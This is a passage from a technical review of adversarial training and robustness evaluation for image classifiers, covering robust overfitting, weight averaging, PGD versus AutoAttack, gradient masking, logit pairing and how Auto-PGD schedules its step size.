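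Wei and colleagues also prove, for a linear model with three classes, that training above a certain perturbation radius discards the shared features even though keeping them would make robust classification more likely. Minimising the loss can therefore conflict with maximising robust accuracy. But training in this proof minimises the average loss over the whole data distribution, so there is no separate training set to overfit.

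The two accounts are compatible, and Wei and colleagues accept that memorisation plays a part. Wang's account has better evidence so far because controlled changes to the learning rate support it. Neither account is conclusive, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists further explanations based on the stability of training and the complexity of what the network represents.

### Stopping early and averaging the weights

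The most reliable remedy is to run PGD on held-out images after every epoch and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy. With 1,000 images and ten steps, this adds about 2% to the number of passes in ten-step training. However, *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) points out that the checkpoints with the best robust accuracy and the best clean accuracy often differ. In Wang and colleagues' plain PGD run, choosing the more robust checkpoint lowered clean accuracy by three points.

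In Rice and colleagues' tests, ordinary regularisation was less effective than early stopping. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 44.8% with the best ℓ2 regularisation setting, 51.2% with cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and 50.9% with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. Early stopping alone gave 53.1%.

Weight averaging raises the peak but doesn't prevent the decline. The next table gives AutoAttack results from Wang and colleagues for an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs.

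| Method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| Weight averaging | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| Weight averaging and CutMix | 49.7% | 49.6% |
| Weight averaging and distillation | 49.8% | 49.4% |
| ReBAT | 51.1% | 51.2% |

The weight average eventually overfits because the contribution of older weights decays. With a decay rate of 0.9995 and batches of 128 images, half of the average comes from the last 3.6 epochs on CIFAR-10. A hundred epochs after the learning rate drops, the weights from before the drop contribute almost nothing. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) also warns that the benefit can depend strongly on the decay rate and on when averaging starts.

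CutMix, which replaces part of an image with a piece of another, works well with averaging. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found that CutMix alone stopped robust accuracy from declining but hardly changed the best checkpoint, while with averaging, robust accuracy kept rising throughout training. They suggest that the average acts like an ensemble, which helps most when its members are equally good. On a wide network trained with TRADES, CutMix gained about three points over random cropping when both used averaging.

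Wang and colleagues' method, ReBAT, penalises disagreement between the current and the averaged network and reduces the learning rate by a smaller factor. They also tried strengthening the attack after the learning rate drop. Training at a radius of 12/255 from then on reduced overfitting and raised the averaged network's accuracy at 8/255 to over 57% under 20-step PGD, while 16/255 lowered robustness. So a stronger attack can reduce robust overfitting if it has a larger radius, but that changes the training objective and usually lowers clean accuracy.

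### Softer labels and more data

Label smoothing takes some probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all classes. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.4, the usual formula gives the correct class a target of 0.64 and every other class 0.04. This weakens the pressure on the network to drive its training loss towards zero by memorising. In Wei and colleagues' linear model, training with smoothing can also keep shared features at larger perturbation radii.

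The experimental evidence is better for distillation, in which the network learns from the output probabilities of another trained network. These probabilities can show that a particular car looks somewhat like a truck, whereas label smoothing gives all wrong classes the same probability. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* reports that well-tuned distillation from a robust network reduces robust overfitting even without weight averaging.

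Adding training images addresses the problem most directly. Rebuffi and colleagues found that robust overfitting disappeared when they added 500,000 images labelled by another classifier. With a set of the same size, Rice and colleagues raised the best robust accuracy of their 18-layer network from 53.3% to 59.8%. But the network's robust accuracy still fluctuated so much between epochs that it averaged only 52.9% at the end, so choosing a checkpoint was still necessary.

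Generated images can serve the same purpose when no suitable real ones exist. Pan and Yao object that leading models now train on hundreds of millions of generated images, which may blur the distinction between training and test data and make models look more robust than they are. Their benchmark of fast training methods therefore excludes extra data.

### Plain and averaged PGD in the 2026 benchmark

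The same benchmark's CIFAR-10 results for PGD training, given below, appear to show a much larger benefit from weight averaging than Wang and colleagues found.

| Test | Plain PGD training | With weight averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.35% | 82.36% |
| PGD-10 | 48.35% | 55.05% |
| PGD-50 | 46.31% | 54.17% |
| AutoAttack | 44.33% | 50.49% |

Averaging seems to raise accuracy under AutoAttack by 6.2 points and lower clean accuracy by 3.0 points. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the robust gain was only 2.4 points at the best checkpoint, and clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Something besides averaging may therefore differ between the two benchmark runs.

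Pan and Yao report using the same settings for every method, including weight averaging and label smoothing with a factor of 0.4. But the plain run evidently lacked weight averaging, so it may have lacked label smoothing too. In that case, the 6.2 points reflect the combined effect of both techniques.

The plain result also looks like an overfitted network. Its clean accuracy of 85.4% and AutoAttack accuracy of 44.3% are closer to Wang and colleagues' last plain checkpoint (84.7% and 42.3%) than to their best one (81.6% and 47.5%). Selecting the checkpoint on held-out images should have prevented this. The smooth learning-rate schedule may be the reason, since Rice and colleagues found that such schedules lower peak robust accuracy. Alternatively, held-out images may have leaked into training, which would make late checkpoints look best. Pan suspected that a network had memorised held-out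 images in one run of a different method, but there is no direct evidence that this happened here.

The difference between the two runs is therefore not a reliable estimate of what averaging contributes.

### Comparing step counts and step sizes

Robust overfitting can lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by five to eight points, whereas increasing the number of attack steps from two to ten gained only 1.6 points in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments at 8/255. A study that compares only final checkpoints may therefore measure how much each run overfitted instead of how good its training attack was. This error may not cancel out between runs, because the amount of overfitting depends on the strength of the attack.

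Robust overfitting is especially likely to distort comparisons at equal compute, because the same number of passes allows 3.7 times as many epochs with two steps as with ten. If the final two-step network is less robust, the extra epochs could be the cause.

Fast training methods probably looked better in early comparisons because the baseline had overfitted. When Rice and colleagues repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the network at the end of training had 48.6% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Mądry and colleagues had reported 50.0% under seven steps and 45.8% under twenty, so their network had probably overfitted too. Free training and FGSM-RS were compared with this baseline, and early stopping could have raised its robust accuracy by about eight percentage points.

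Short schedules reduce robust overfitting. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, 50 epochs of FGSM-RS with a cyclic learning rate ended at 46.8%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 comparison used only 30 epochs, so robust overfitting is unlikely to explain much of the difference they found between two and ten steps. Their comparison doesn't show whether that difference would persist in longer training with weight averaging.

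To compare step counts or step sizes fairly, researchers should select every checkpoint with the same held-out attack, which should be at least as strong as the strongest training attack in the comparison. They should also report robust accuracy on the training images and results for the final checkpoint. If two settings perform similarly at their best checkpoints but differently at their final ones, the difference comes from overfitting. If their best checkpoints perform differently across several seeds, the training attack is a more plausible cause.

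## When a PGD test overstates robustness

Accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and it can be close to the true value or far above it. Researchers can compute the exact worst case for small networks, but for larger ones they can only run other attacks and see how much lower the accuracy goes. These comparisons suggest that PGD overstates the robustness of most PGD-trained networks by a few percentage points, but some other defences have scored 70% under PGD with almost no robustness.

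### Small networks with a known worst case

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) turned the search for an adversarial example into an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU unit, a 0-or-1 variable records whether the unit outputs zero or passes its input through. With these variables fixed, the network is linear and the search is easy. Each unit that can switch doubles the number of combinations, but most units never switch within a small cube. In one MNIST network with 400 units, only about 55 could switch around a typical image. For each image, the solver finds an adversarial example, proves that none exists, or gives up after 20 minutes.

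The table compares accuracy under PGD with the exact result. The first network was trained on PGD examples, and the others were trained with certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

| Network and radius | Accuracy under PGD | Worst-case accuracy | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training, 0.1 | 91.0% | 90.3% | 0.7 |
| MNIST, certified training, 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% | 0.3 |
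| MNIST, certified training, 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 1.1 |
| MNIST, certified training, 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 3.1 |
| MNIST, certified training, 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, certified training, 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.4–22.7% | 0.8–1.1 |

PGD's estimates were close at small radii, but their error grew quickly on MNIST as the radius increased. For a second PGD-trained network at a radius of 0.1, the solver left 3% of the images undecided, so the network's 95.9% score under PGD could be too high by 0.1 to 3.1 points.

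Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD with a single random start nearly always succeeded when an image had an adversarial example close by, but failed much more often when the nearest one was almost a full radius away. They attribute the difference to how many starting points lead PGD to an adversarial example. If the nearest one is at a distance of 0.39 and the radius is 0.4, nearly all of the cube is free of adversarial examples, and few starting points are likely to lead to one.

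A network could look robust under PGD if most of its adversarial examples were just inside the perturbation radius. Training on PGD examples might unintentionally encourage this, because it corrects only the errors that PGD finds.

### PGD and AutoAttack on larger networks

Exact verification is too slow for the networks in most robustness papers, so the best available check on a PGD result is a stronger attack. In Pan and Yao's April 2026 benchmark, the plain PGD-trained network had 46.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 44.33% under AutoAttack, a gap of about 2 points. With weight averaging, the gap was 3.7 points.

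These gaps are small, but they differ between training methods, so PGD can rank methods in the wrong order. LIET, a single-step method, scored 55.97% under 50-step PGD, 1.8 points above PGD training with weight averaging, but 49.99% under AutoAttack, half a point below it. The order also reversed on CIFAR-100. A lead of one or two points under PGD is therefore poor evidence that one training method is better than another.

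Some single-step methods have much larger gaps. SSAT, the method with variable perturbation lengths from Kim, Lee and Lee, scored 51.5% under 50-step PGD and 38.3% under AutoAttack. The standard deviations across three seeds were 0.6 and 1.6 points, so PGD overstated the robustness of every run.

ELLE averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD and 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points that suggests two ordinary runs and one collapse. If the two ordinary runs scored alike, the published figures imply roughly these accuracies:

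| Attack | Two ordinary runs | Third run |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 53% | 47% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 52% | 42% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 52% | 37% |
| AutoAttack | 47% | 3% |

The third network had practically no robustness, but its score under 50-step PGD was still 37%. That score was falling with every increase in the number of steps, while the other two networks' scores had levelled off. If a score is still falling as steps are added, the attack is too weak.

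### The 2020 re-test

Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and used it to re-test more than 50 models from 35 papers. Of the 49 networks without random components, 13 lost more than ten percentage points of their published robust accuracy, and eight of those lost more than 30. Seven of the nine results for randomised defences also fell by more than ten points.

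Some networks that seemed more robust than those from standard adversarial training turned out to be less robust. One paper reported 68.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, but AutoAttack reduced this to 36.5%. Under the same attack, the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with the standard method kept 44.0%.

AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of every network but one. For that network, the published figure was 52.81%, from a variant of PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. So a PGD-type attack with enough computation can match AutoAttack on some networks.

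The re-test doesn't measure PGD's error alone, because the original papers used various attacks, some weaker than PGD, and some papers tested only part of the test set. Comparing the individual attacks in AutoAttack is more informative about where PGD goes wrong. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls. One version maximises cross-entropy, the usual training loss, and the other maximises a ratio of differences between class scores. Another attack, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradients. The table gives accuracy under each attack for six of the networks.

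| Network | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, score ratio | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Rice and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 85.3% | 57.0% | 53.4% | 61.4% | 53.4% |
| Level-set training, CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Replacement for the cross-entropy loss, CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
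| k-winners-take-all units, CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 98.5% | 90.6% | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% |

On the fourth network, the cross-entropy attack left accuracy at 89.5%, although the network had no robustness. On the fifth, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer, Square Attack did better than either version of Auto-PGD.

### A fixed step size and a loss that levels off

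An attack with a fixed step size can jump back and forth across a maximum, so it may be no closer to the maximum after 1,000 steps than after 10.

Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on networks trained with PGD or TRADES, using seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few iterations for all but the smallest step sizes, which did not give better final results. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss on all of these networks, even with far fewer steps. The loss may therefore level off because of the step size and starting point, even though a higher maximum exists elsewhere in the cube. The number of steps is also a bad measure of an attack's strength for this reason.

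The best step size also varied between networks. Steps of 2ε, which jump from one face of the cube to the other, did badly on most networks but best on a few with misleading gradients. Croce and Hein suggest that such large steps turn PGD into a partly informed random search, which misleading gradients affect less. Someone who tests a new defence with one familiar step size can't know in advance whether it suits that network.

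On average, though, the step size mattered much less than the loss. Across 43 networks, with 100 steps and five restarts for each attack, the most dependable fixed-step version left an average accuracy of 54.8% when maximising cross-entropy. Auto-PGD, which adjusts the step size automatically, left 54.0% with the same loss and 48.5% with the score ratio. The average includes several broken defences, so the difference between the losses would be smaller on ordinary PGD-trained networks.

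### Cross-entropy gradients that vanish

The trouble with cross-entropy follows from its formula. Let zᵢ be the network's score, or logit, for class i, and let y be the correct class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pᵢ by dividing exp(zᵢ) by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes. The loss is then

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log( sum over all classes j of exp(zⱼ) )

Differentiating the second form with respect to the input gives

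gradient of L = (p_y − 1) · gradient of z_y + sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ · gradient of zᵢ

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the terms can be grouped:

gradient of L = sum over wrong classes i of pᵢ · (gradient of zᵢ − gradient of z_y)

Each bracket is the direction that raises one wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, multiplied by the probability of that wrong class. If the network is almost certain of the correct answer, these probabilities are all close to zero, and so is the gradient.

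With two classes, if the correct logit leads by m, the wrong class has probability 1/(1 + exp(m)). A lead of 5 gives 0.0067, and a lead of 100 gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. In exact arithmetic, such a small probability would not affect PGD, because a sign step has the same length however small the gradient is. But 32-bit floating-point numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and become zero soon after. The sign of a zero gradient is zero, so the perturbation does not change.

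Rounding can distort the gradient even earlier. At leads above about 17, a 32-bit float stores p_y as exactly 1, so the term for lowering the correct logit, which contains p_y − 1, disappears from the computed gradient. The remaining terms only account for raising the wrong logits, so some of the gradient's signs may be wrong.

The size of the logits doesn't measure robustness. Multiplying every logit by ten turns a gap of 10 between the top two into a gap of 100, but it doesn't change the predicted label of any clean or perturbed image.

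Croce and Hein showed this on the level-set network in the table. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images with each divisor. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was exactly zero and the attack had very little effect. Rescaling the logits did not change the network's decisions, but the same attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. The score ratio avoids the problem because it stays the same when all the logits are multiplied by a constant.

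The network's own authors had not made this mistake. They had reported 43.2%, only three points above the AutoAttack result.

Cross-entropy has another weakness, even when the gradients are accurate. A higher loss doesn't always change the label, which is the attacker's goal. For example, one perturbation might leave the correct class at 40% and spread the other 60% evenly over nine classes, so the loss is 0.92 but the label is still correct. Another might leave the correct class at 45% and give 55% to a single other class, so the label is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. Of these two, an attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would produce the first.

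Targeting particular wrong classes makes a PGD test less likely to overstate robustness. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Auto-PGD left 64.4% accuracy when it maximised cross-entropy, 49.0% when it used the score ratio, and 37.3% when it targeted each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

### Gradient masking

In gradient masking, adversarial examples exist but the gradients don't lead to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence's design can cause this. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that were claimed to resist an attacker who knows the weights. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six completely and one partially.

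Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because part of the network is not differentiable. One defence replaced each pixel value with a "thermometer" code. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and so does any other value between 0.6 and 0.7. Changing a pixel has no effect until its value crosses a threshold, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth approximation in the backward pass, which gave slightly wrong but still useful gradients. At a radius of 0.031, their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the original authors' attack.

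Masked gradients can undermine adversarial training as well as the robustness test. A stronger attack cut the accuracy of an adversarially trained thermometer network from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% measured for Mądry and colleagues' network, which does not use thermometer encoding. The thermometer network had been trained against the weaker attack from the original thermometer paper, so it never learned to resist anything stronger.

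Defences that make random choices at test time produce stochastic gradients. Each gradient is computed on one random version of the network, but the next prediction uses another. One such defence randomly switched off units in each layer and was originally tested with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. It kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack in its original evaluation, but an attack that averaged over the random choices reduced this to 0.0%.

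Gradients typically vanish or explode when a defence runs a long computation on the image before classifying it, because the backward pass multiplies the derivatives of all the stages. If each of 200 stages halves the gradient, the product is about 10⁻⁶⁰, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, the product is about 10³⁵. PixelDefend, which first cleans the image with a generative model, had a reported accuracy of 46% under attack. An attack that approximated the gradient of the cleaning stage reduced that accuracy to 9%.

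Masking often leaves signs in the results. An attack with full access to the thermometer network's weights left its accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples made for a different network reduced it to 67%. Full access should never make an attack weaker, so the full-access attack must have been failing.

Athalye and colleagues found no signs of gradient masking in Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network and could not disprove the claims about its robustness. PGD training therefore does not inherently mask gradients, but networks can learn to mask them during training, as in catastrophic overfitting.

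### Logit pairing

Logit pairing shows how much a PGD test can depend on its settings. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed penalizing a network during training for giving different logits to the clean and perturbed versions of an image. The paper reported that this raised accuracy under attack from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet at a radius of 16/255. The test used targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label and so are easier to resist than attacks that accept any error.

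Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that came with the published code. Its evaluation script ran PGD for 20 steps, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. With their own version of PGD and up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong label on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack lowered accuracy to 0.1%.

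Plots of the loss around test images showed that it was sometimes bumpier than in an ordinary network and lower close to the image. PGD needed more steps to get through this region, but it still succeeded. So the penalty had made the attack slower without making the network more robust.

Their result does not directly refute the published figure. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but told them that the figure came from other, unreleased models.

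Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended the tests to more datasets and to two other methods from the same paper. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of different clean images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Neither needs adversarial examples in training, so both take less compute.

The attacks were strengthened first by searching over step sizes and numbers of steps, then by adding restarts. In units of 1/255, the MNIST radius was 76.5, which is 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the CIFAR-10 radius was 16. Step sizes below use the same units. On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55, the improved attack took 200 steps of 50, and the strongest ran the improved attack with 10,000 restarts. On CIFAR-10, the default attack took 10 steps of 2, the improved attack took 400 steps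 of 4, and the strongest ran the improved attack with 100 restarts.

| Dataset and training method | Default attack | More and larger steps | With restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, PGD training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
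| CIFAR-10, adversarial logit pairing | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |

Logit squeezing looked 11 points more robust than PGD training on CIFAR-10 under the default attack, but was five points less robust under the strongest attack. The default attack would have been a poor choice even without gradient masking, because ten steps of size 2 can move at most 20 units along each coordinate, and the cube of allowed perturbations is 32 units wide.

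On MNIST, taking more and larger steps exposed only part of the weakness. Exposing the rest required restarts, and the strongest attack could use up to two million gradients per image, compared with 40 for the default. Few evaluations can use that much computation. A single run of SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from loss values at nearby points, could not replace the stronger attack, because it left the logit-squeezing network at 54.1% accuracy.

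Adversarial logit pairing held up better in these tests than the two low-compute methods. On CIFAR-10 it scored four points higher than PGD training, even under the strongest attack. On MNIST the lead was only 0.9 points, about the size of the sampling error on the 1,000 test images. On Tiny ImageNet, the robust accuracy of the fine-tuned model that Kannan and colleagues had released fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. When Mosbach and colleagues combined the penalty with adversarial training on that dataset, it raised robust accuracy by 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. They could not tell whether the remaining gains came from real robustness or from a loss surface that still hindered the attack.

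### Is PGD a universal first-order adversary?

Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from many starting points ended at similar losses, and conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. The conjecture nearly held for their own CIFAR-10 network in the re-test, where accuracy was 44.8% under cross-entropy Auto-PGD alone and 44.0% under all four attacks combined.

The conjecture fails for other networks, including some trained with PGD. On Rice and colleagues' network, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 57.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 53.4% with the score ratio. Both attacks use only gradients, so the cross-entropy attack cannot be universal. The score-ratio attack ran nine times per image, once for each wrong class, but the extra runs would have gained little if every gradient attack reached an equally good maximum. On the adversarially trained version of the network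 that used a different loss in place of cross-entropy, the same two attacks reduced accuracy to 57.1% and 43.5%.

Even when restarts of one attack reach similar losses, another attack may find a higher one. On a network whose gradients have vanished, for example, each run stays at its starting point, and the final losses can be almost identical but far below the maximum. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss rise a long way before it levelled off, so their attack was clearly working, but they could not tell from the agreement between runs how much higher another attack might push the loss.

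PGD runs from different starting points don't always reach similar losses. Mosbach and colleagues ran PGD from 10,000 starting points on single images, using the MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing. On some images, only a good starting point led to a high loss. They marked a loss of 2.3, above which the correct class has a probability below 10%. One of the other nine classes must then have a higher probability, so the network mislabels the image. A test with a few restarts could easily miss the rare runs that exceed this loss.

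The conjecture does not cover attacks that use no gradients, and these can also find errors that PGD misses. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 88.6%, two points lower than either version of Auto-PGD did.

There is good evidence that, on a network trained with ordinary PGD at a standard radius, a well-tuned PGD test usually measures robust accuracy to within about five percentage points of the best known attack. This evidence doesn't extend to a new defence, a modified loss or a single-step method, where the error has ranged from a few points to the entire reported accuracy.

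AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, though sometimes a close one. For one MNIST network in the re-test, the original paper reported 96.4% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack lowered this to 94.0%. The network's certified accuracy is 93.3%, so AutoAttack's figure was within 0.7 points of the true robust accuracy. For the network with k-winners-take-all units, AutoAttack's 18.5% was still too high. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack more queries and ten restarts, accuracy on 500 images fell to 8.0%.

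## How to run a robustness evaluation

PGD at common settings can overstate robustness, so a sound evaluation starts with PGD tuned to the network, followed by AutoAttack. If the defence has unusual parts or the results look odd, the tester also needs attacks written for that defence.

The attack only has to run on images that the network classifies correctly, since the others already count as errors. Using more images makes the estimate of robust accuracy more precise. Near 50% robust accuracy, the standard error is about 1.6 points on 1,000 images and 0.5 points on the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000, so a one-point difference on 1,000 images could easily be sampling noise.

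### Tuning the steps and restarts

Training uses the final perturbation of each attack, but a test should check the predicted label after every step of every restart. An image counts as broken if the label is wrong at any of those checks. Suppose two runs each break 10 of 100 images, and six of those images are the same. Together they break 14, so robust accuracy is 86%. Averaging the two runs would give 90%, which is too high because an attacker can use whichever run works on a given image.

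Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) scored their attack this way in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* and reported how they tuned it. They trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 plus 500,000 images without human labels. For the attack, they used five restarts at a radius of 8/255 and tried three step sizes, shown here in pixel units.

| Steps | Step of 1.3/255 | Step of 2.6/255 | Step of 5.1/255 |
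|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 63.4% | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| 40 | 62.8% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 60 | 62.6% | 62.5% | 62.8% |

Repeating the same attack changed the result by only about 0.05 points, so most of these differences are real. The attack with the smallest step size was still improving at 60 steps, while the one with the middle step size had stopped improving at 40. They chose 40 steps of size 2.6/255 and then varied the number of restarts. Accuracy fell from 62.7% with two restarts to 62.5% with four, 62.4% with eight and 62.3% with 20.

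By the usual standards, this attack had converged. A single 20-step run with a common step size left 63.1% accuracy, and ten times as much compute lowered that by only 0.6 points. But Croce and Hein tested the same network with AutoAttack, which lowered accuracy to 59.5%. One run of Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss reached 61.7% with 100 gradients per image, half as many as the tuned attack used. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with a different loss, accounted for almost all of the remaining difference. If accuracy barely changes across a tuning table, this kind of attack can lower it little further, but another kind may still lower it substantially.

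Restarts matter more on some networks. Carmon and colleagues report that their attack left an adversarially pre-trained network with 57.7% accuracy, while another group's attack with 1,000 restarts left it with 52.9%. The second figure was measured on only a tenth of the test set, so part of the difference could be sampling error.

For a new network, a reasonable sweep uses step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, the three that Croce and Hein compared. The tester then doubles the number of steps until neither the loss nor the accuracy changes, and increases the number of restarts in the same way. Each radius needs its own sweep. Carmon and colleagues tried step sizes between 0.001 and 0.005 (on the 0-to-1 scale) at a radius of 0.008, and up to 0.02 at a radius of 0.039.

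### A margin loss, and Adam in place of sign steps

The sweep should cover a margin loss as well as cross-entropy. The simplest one is the largest wrong logit minus the correct logit:

M = (largest zᵢ among the wrong classes) − z_y

The logit-margin loss is positive exactly when the network mislabels the image, so maximising it directly targets misclassification. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, found that attacks using this loss gave lower accuracies than those using cross-entropy. But it isn't always stronger. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which also uses a logit margin, left Carmon and colleagues' network at 64.9% accuracy, above every PGD result. Running both losses and keeping the worse outcome for each image avoids having to guess which is stronger.

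Qin and colleagues also replaced the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size. While a coordinate's gradient keeps its sign, Adam moves it by about the full step size, much as a sign step would. If the gradient alternates between 1 and −1, the running average shrinks to about 0.05 with Adam's usual settings, so the coordinate moves only about a twentieth of a full step. This damps the back-and-forth movement that sign steps produce near a maximum. However, Adam stalls when gradients are much smaller than the constant added to its denominator, usually 10⁻⁸, whereas a sign step would still move.

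Their untargeted attack took 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. The step size was 0.1 for the first 100 steps, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. They report that Adam was consistently stronger than sign steps, and that reducing the step size helped most on networks with obfuscated gradients. At a radius of 8/255 the cube is about 0.063 wide, so the first Adam step can move a coordinate from any point to a face.

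The paper's strongest attack targeted each wrong class separately. The table compares it with weaker attacks on three wide networks for CIFAR-10. Local linearity regularisation (LLR) is the paper's own training method, which penalises the gap between the loss and its linear approximation.

| Training method | 20 sign steps | Adam, margin loss | Adam, each wrong class in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
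| LLR | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |
| TRADES | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |

PGD training ranked first under the weakest attack and last under the strongest. The columns differ in optimiser, loss and number of restarts, so they don't show how much Adam contributed. Other evidence suggests that Adam isn't essential. For LLR, Qin and colleagues ran 20 restarts against each of nine wrong classes, or 36,000 gradients for an image that survived them all. Targeted Auto-PGD, which uses sign steps, reached nearly the same accuracy with 900 gradients.

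### Auto-PGD step by step

Auto-PGD automates most of this tuning. It starts with steps long enough to cross the whole cube, and shortens them only when progress stalls. After an ordinary first step, each iteration goes like this:

```
η ← 2ε                                   first step size

repeat for each step k:
    z ← clip( x_k + η · sign(gradient at x_k) )
    x_(k+1) ← clip( x_k + 0.75 · (z − x_k) + 0.25 · (x_k − x_(k−1)) )
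    store x_(k+1) if its loss is the highest so far

    at a checkpoint, if progress has stalled:
        η ← η / 2
        x_(k+1) ← the stored point
```

Here "clip" enforces both the perturbation radius and the valid pixel range. The second update line adds momentum by combining three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous movement. Suppose a coordinate has just moved from −2 to 2, the step size is 4, and the gradient now points back down. Plain PGD would return it to −2 and could keep alternating between the two values. With momentum, it moves only to 2 − 3 + 1 = 0.

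At each checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss;
- the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged, and the highest loss found has not improved since then.

The second condition detects cycles in which most steps raise the loss slightly but an occasional step erases all the gains. After halving the step size, the search resumes from the best point found so far, because short steps are most useful near a good candidate.

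The checkpoints are fixed fractions of the total number of steps. The first comes after 22%, and each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, with a minimum of 6%. For 100 steps at a radius of 8, this gives the following schedule.

| Checkpoint | Steps since the last one | Steps that must raise the loss | Step size if every checkpoint halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22 | 17 | 8 |
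| 41 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| 57 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 70 | 13 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 | 10 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 87 | 7 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 93 | 6 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 99 | 6 | 5 | 0.0625 |

With 1,000 steps, the first checkpoint moves to step 220. The attack explores with large steps for longer, so the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. The user sets only the number of steps, and should set it at the start to the number that will actually be run, because stopping a 1,000-step run after 100 steps would leave the step size at its initial 2ε.

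Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD, which used steps of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack used the same amount of compute. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss above, and 35 with the DLR loss described next. This is a demanding comparison because the best fixed step can differ between networks.

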